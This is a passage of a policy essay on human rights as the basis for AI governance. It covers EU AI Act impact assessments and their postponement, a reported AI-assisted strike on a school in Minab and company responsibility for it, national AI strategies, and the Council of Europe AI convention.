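| Report | Give outsiders enough to judge the response | Send the results to the market surveillance authority |
| Remedy | Help to repair harm the company caused or contributed to | Describe the arrangements for complaints |

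Article 27 is weakest on consultation and action. A welfare office could complete the form without speaking to any claimants, and it does not need the authority's approval before switching the system on. Penalties are also uncertain, because the Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover omits Article 27. National law therefore mostly determines the penalties, and each country decides whether and how far public bodies can be fined.

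As of December 2026, nobody has to make the assessment. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could start using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never have to assess it, as long as the design didn't change significantly. The same regulation lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, which avoids duplication but may encourage them to concentrate on privacy.

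One official reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. That is a fair reason to give developers more time, since they can use standards to prove compliance, but a weaker reason to postpone Article 27. A welfare office needs some information from the developer, but it can work out for itself who its claimants are and what a wrong decision would do to them.

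Campaigners objected to the change. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, concludes that it weakens the Act. *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a centre for non-profit law, predicts that developers will rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline. By contrast, Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes merely buy time. Her criticism is hard to apply to Article 27, which asks for six descriptions and lets deployers rely on earlier assessments of similar cases.

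A firm deadline would not by itself produce good assessments. In a study summarised by FRA (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop, use or study high-risk AI and found that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Developers generally knew about privacy and discrimination but often overlooked other rights. For example, developers of software that assesses children's reading often failed to consider the right to education. Many relied on human oversight, although a supervisor may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes. The study rests on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so it cannot show how common these failings are. Still, its findings suggest that Donahoe and Metzger were right to want technologists to study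 human rights.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. During the war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed children. The attacking forces reportedly used an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, and that system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude.

The reason the strike hit a school is disputed, as is the role of software. Outdated intelligence, an ignored warning and too much reliance on AI are all possible causes, and more than one could have contributed. Software can process an out-of-date record as designed, and an officer can then approve the result without checking it.

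If American forces carried out the strike, the duty to respect the children's right to life applies first, because a military strike is the state's own act and the duty to protect concerns abuse by third parties. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the civil and political covenant imposed that duty on the United States. The covenant covers people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long taken this to exclude people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose interpretations carry weight but are not binding, disagrees. In 2018 it extended the right to life to people outside a state's control if the state's military activities affect them directly and foreseeably.

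The laws of war apply whichever side is right. They forbid attacks on civilians and require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that, during hostilities, these rules determine whether a killing violates the right to life. A mistaken strike can be lawful, but if commanders used old intelligence when they could have checked it, or disregarded a warning, there is a strong case that they broke the rule on verification. The state would then owe compensation, but the families would struggle to obtain it because governments usually bring such claims against each other and US law bars most suits over US combat operations.

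The Guiding Principles also say that companies should respect the laws of war during armed conflict. What Palantir owes depends on whether its software contributed to the choice of target. If it did, Palantir should help provide a remedy. If the company was only linked to the strike through its customer, it should use its leverage to prevent another strike, but it owes the families no remedy. Under Donahoe and Metzger's looser wording, it might owe them a remedy in either case.

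The same distinction applies to Anthropic, which is a step further away because it reportedly supplies a model inside another company's system. Its difficulty is with tracking, because a company cannot check whether it is preventing harm without knowing what its model did, and a military customer's secrecy may make that impossible to find out. Under the Guiding Principles, it should then seek more leverage or consider withdrawing. Amnesty International's *Global* records that the organisation wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on 5 May 2026 about the human rights risks of military uses of generative AI. OpenAI replied a week later, and Anthropic had not replied by publication.

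No one is well placed to enforce any of this. The EU AI Act excludes systems exclusively for military use. Under the Guiding Principles, the state where a company's abuse occurs must secure a remedy. Here that state is Iran, which has no practical power over Palantir. International law does not generally require the United States to regulate what its companies do abroad. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's home state should step in when a country at war cannot protect its people, but this assumes that the home state is outside the conflict. In this case the United States was fighting the war and reportedly using the software, and its military would hold the records most likely to show whether either company contributed.

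## Whether governments accept human rights as the basis of AI policy

Donahoe and Metzger's fourth reason is that human rights have a standing with governments that no new ethics code can match. This claim about acceptance can be checked against the treaties governments have ratified, what they write in their AI policies and how they then behave.

### Why existing rights might carry more weight than new codes

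Donahoe and Metzger point out that states negotiated the human rights framework together, that many have written it into their constitutions and regulations, and that states violating it risk censure from others. An ethics code puts no such pressure on anyone who took no part in drafting it. For example, if Microsoft publishes principles on facial recognition, a rival that sells cameras to the police can ignore them.

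A company can also change its own rules, as Google did in February 2025 when it deleted from its AI principles a list of uses it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. A state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights cannot withdraw so easily, because the treaty has no withdrawal clause. When North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving, the UN replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed.

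The point about drafting also counts against the Universal Declaration. The UN had 58 members in 1948, of which 48 voted for the Declaration and eight abstained, among them the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. The Declaration became widely accepted later because newly independent states helped to negotiate the two covenants, and more than 170 states have now ratified each of them. An ethics code could in principle gain acceptance the same way.

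Donahoe and Metzger add that even governments with no real commitment to human rights often describe their conduct in human rights language. A government that claims to respect privacy has conceded that others may judge it by that standard, so it has to answer criticism by disputing the facts or pleading an exception. But the language is easy to adopt, and an insincere government may use the same words as a sincere one.

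Finally, they predict that a global AI framework negotiated "given current global political trends" would probably leave out some existing commitments to human dignity, because authoritarian governments want to weaken human rights in digital matters. They therefore want democratic governments to defend the existing framework and persuade reluctant states to support it. They offer no evidence for the prediction, but governments have since negotiated a regional AI treaty that partly tests it.

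### What the United States and China have ratified

Donahoe and Metzger describe the framework as resting on "decades of global consensus", but China and the United States have each left one covenant unratified, and both gaps matter for AI. China has not ratified the civil and political covenant, which protects privacy, and Donahoe and Metzger's example of AI surveillance is the constant monitoring of law-abiding people in Chinese cities. Because China has signed the covenant, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not obliged to comply with its terms.

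The United States has not ratified the economic and social covenant, so it has no duty under that treaty towards workers who lose their jobs to AI. It ratified the civil and political covenant, but declared that its main articles would not be enforceable in American courts without further legislation.

The two leading AI powers have each accepted the human rights framework only in part, so "consensus" is too strong a word. The framework still compares favorably with companies' ethics codes, none of which binds either government.

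### How national AI strategies treat human rights

Metzger helped gather more direct evidence a year later. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2020) reviewed governments' published plans for gaining the benefits of AI and limiting its harms. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, commissioned the review. Canada had adopted the first such strategy in 2017.

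The first edition covers 29 national strategies, one from the EU and one from the Nordic and Baltic states, all formally adopted before 1 January 2020. Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger (2021) moved the cut-off to 1 March 2021 in a second edition under the same title, which covers more than 30 states and the same two regional groups. A strategy counted even if it had no funding. The team worked from English texts and translations, so they could not read Poland's strategy for the first edition, or the Polish, Cypriot, Latvian and Indonesian strategies for the second. They also interviewed seven human rights defenders and experts on AI governance.

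The review was not an independent test of the 2019 article. Metzger co-wrote both, the review repeats the article's four reasons, and its acknowledgements list Donahoe among those who gave interviews or comments. But its findings are easier to believe because they were mostly disappointing for people who favour a human rights approach.

Most of the strategies mentioned human rights, though Bradley and colleagues give no exact figure. Most of those did so in passing or to acknowledge the government's general commitments, and fewer named particular rights. The counts below come from Bradley and colleagues' lists of governments for each right.

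| Right | Entries in the first edition | Entries in the second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 14 | 15 |
| Equality and non-discrimination | 12 | 14 |
| Effective remedy | 4 | 4 |
| Freedom of thought and expression, access to information | 3 | 3 |
| Work | 2 | 2 |

These numbers are approximate. The second edition reports that Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay emphasised human rights throughout their strategies, yet none has an entry. China and South Korea are listed under privacy, although Bradley and colleagues found that East Asian strategies did not use the human rights framework. A government could apparently be listed for discussing privacy without treating it as a right.

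Still, the gap between the number of strategies that mention privacy and the number that mention a right to a remedy is large enough to be meaningful. A government that wants to attract AI companies needs rules on data anyway, and the strategies of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates presented data regulation mainly as a way to win business. A right to a remedy offers no commercial benefit and exposes the government to complaints. That may be why so few strategies mention it, though the review did not test this explanation.

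Many strategies had a whole section on the future of work, some with fairly specific plans for retraining, but the count for work is low because almost none connected the subject with the right to work. Finland's first strategy mentioned forecasts of fewer jobs and less secure earnings, then dismissed them in the next sentence without evidence. Its later reports took the problem more seriously.

The great majority of countries that explicitly mentioned human rights were in Europe. European governments that didn't mention them may still accept them, because interviewees said that some take human rights for granted as the basis of policy. Bradley and colleagues thought these governments should state the commitment explicitly anyway, partly because other countries copy their strategies.

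In their AI strategies, governments were often precise about funding research and recruiting specialists but vague about protecting rights. Some, such as China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, give human rights a low priority in policy generally. Others may have feared that restrictions would hurt them in economic or military competition, or may not have known what a strategy that respected rights would look like.

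### Denmark, Singapore and "human-centric" AI

Denmark was one of the exceptions. Its strategy set out six principles grounded in human rights: self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. It also included commitments that an outsider could check, such as a data ethics council, clearer legal responsibility for AI and better use of data by businesses. Denmark also planned to promote this approach abroad.

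Singapore promised "human-centered approaches" to studying the long-term risks of AI, and wanted sociologists, ethicists, economists and lawyers to help assess those risks. This is a sensible way to find risks, but it does not establish what Singapore owes people harmed by AI systems. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three possible meanings of "human-centric". It could mean that people's rights come before everything else, that humans stay involved at every stage of an AI process, or that policy should focus on people without particular attention to their rights. Few of the strategies that used the term made clear which meaning applied, and Hungary's left the definition for later.

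Japan and South Korea have ratified both covenants and used similar language, so the phrase doesn't necessarily show that a government wants to avoid legal commitments. Donahoe and Metzger also used similar language when they headed part of their article "A Human-Centered Ethics for AI". Singapore has ratified neither covenant, so a wish to avoid legal commitments could explain its choice of the phrase.

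European institutions with strong human rights commitments still use the term "human-centred". The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* records that its parliamentary assembly called for a "human-centred" AI transition in October 2026. A month later, the European Parliament said that AI use in EU institutions should remain "human-centred" and under human oversight (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The term alone is therefore poor evidence of whether an institution is committed to human rights.

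### Words and conduct

Russia's strategy made the protection of human rights an obligatory principle for developing and using AI, and it mentioned the right to work. At the time, Freedom House gave Russia 20 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. In the 2019 article, this kind of language is a sign that human rights have legitimacy. In the first edition of the review, Bradley and colleagues treat it as a danger, because a government with little desire to protect anyone may include it to make a strategy look legitimate. Both interpretations can be correct, because a standard has some authority if governments want to appear to meet it, even if some of them want only to appear to.

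The Netherlands had a much better record. Its strategy was among the few that discussed human rights in depth, and the country has an entry in the table for every right except work. Yet the Dutch tax authority had used for years a risk model that counted foreign nationality against parents who claimed childcare benefits, and in January 2021 the government resigned over the wider scandal. The reviews cover only the text of the strategies, so they cannot show whether people in countries with better strategies were better protected.

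In another Dutch case, in February 2020, a court in The Hague used human rights law to halt SyRI, a system that combined government data to identify people likely to commit welfare fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty. The claimants won because the treaty binds the Netherlands and the court was willing to apply it. A mention of privacy in a national strategy would not have given them a binding treaty or a court willing to apply one.

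### Human rights as a floor

Bradley and colleagues argue that human rights should be the "floor" on which any other approach, including AI ethics, builds. A government may demand more than human rights law does, but it should not use an ethics code to permit what that law forbids.

They had a practical reason for treating human rights as a minimum. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had found eight common themes in AI principles. Privacy and non-discrimination overlap closely with human rights, but professional responsibility and human control of technology have a less obvious basis in them. A government might therefore turn to ethics because it finds human rights too narrow, but it might also do so because it finds them too restrictive. Treating rights as a minimum lets governments add ethical principles but not use them to avoid human rights.

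This position is more modest than the 2019 claim that AI needs no new normative principles, and easier to defend. However, the idea of a floor does not help governments resolve conflicts between rights. A government that requires platforms to remove more AI-generated abuse protects the people depicted, but it may also restrict lawful speech. Adding protection for one right can therefore take another below the minimum. Bradley and colleagues advise governments to think through such conflicts early, and human rights law has tests for them.

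They make six recommendations to governments:

- Discuss human rights explicitly in every part of the strategy, with attention to vulnerable groups.
- Commit to specific steps, with deadlines and named bodies where possible.
- Create incentives or requirements, such as tying research funding to human rights impact assessments.
- Check whether people harmed by AI can complain and obtain a remedy under existing procedures.
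- Promote human rights in regional and international negotiations on AI.
- Include human rights experts and affected communities in the drafting.

An annex provides a tool for assessing a strategy against human rights. It divides a typical strategy into thirteen components, from research and data to regulation and foreign policy. This addresses a weakness the team found even in better strategies, which often discussed human rights only in the section on ethics. A plan for AI in hospitals, for example, should cover privacy and discrimination as well as the hoped-for improvements in health.

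### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It began work on a possible AI treaty in 2019 and, on 5 September 2024, opened for signature what it describes as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Governments that join must repeatedly assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also make sure that people affected by a decision made with AI have enough information to challenge it, and that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

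The treaty's drafters built on existing human rights and added rules for AI, which is close to what Donahoe and Metzger recommended. Signatories outside Europe include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). China, Russia and India have not signed.

Many governments have signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but the Council of Europe lists only the EU as a party. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty register also shows no other ratification in entries up to 29 June (Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*).

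The treaty is not in force because only the EU has ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even if four more ratifications followed in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027. Switzerland has signed the treaty but does not plan to consult on its implementing law until spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

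The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not apply to national defence, so it would not cover the software reportedly used in the war on Iran even if the United States ratified it. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. Research and development are also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

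Governments can also choose whether to regulate private companies by applying the treaty's provisions directly or by taking other measures that meet its aims. The EU has declared that it will rely on its AI Act, so delays to the Act also delay part of what the treaty offers people harmed by companies.

This gives some support to the prediction that a new agreement would protect less. The civil and political covenant requires a state that restricts expression for national security to show that the restriction is necessary, whereas the AI convention lets a state leave national security activities outside the treaty entirely. The governments that negotiated the convention were mostly democratic, and including China and Russia would probably have weakened it further. But the convention, though narrower than the covenants, leaves existing human rights obligations in place and adds procedures that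 the covenants lack.

### What governments have agreed at the UN

Governments have gone further in non-binding texts. In November 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and China was among the states that adopted it. The United States was not then a member. Such wide adoption weakens the 2019 claim that human rights have global support and ethics codes do not. But the recommendation is also a good example of an ethics code that treats human rights as a minimum, since it lists respect for them first among its values and then adds others, such as care for the environment.

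In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on AI drafted by the United States. It repeated the principle from 2012 that people's offline rights deserve the same protection online, and extended it to the whole life cycle of AI systems. It also called on states not to use systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The resolution excludes military AI and creates no procedure for deciding which systems cannot comply, so a government can support it and still decide for itself whether its own surveillance does.
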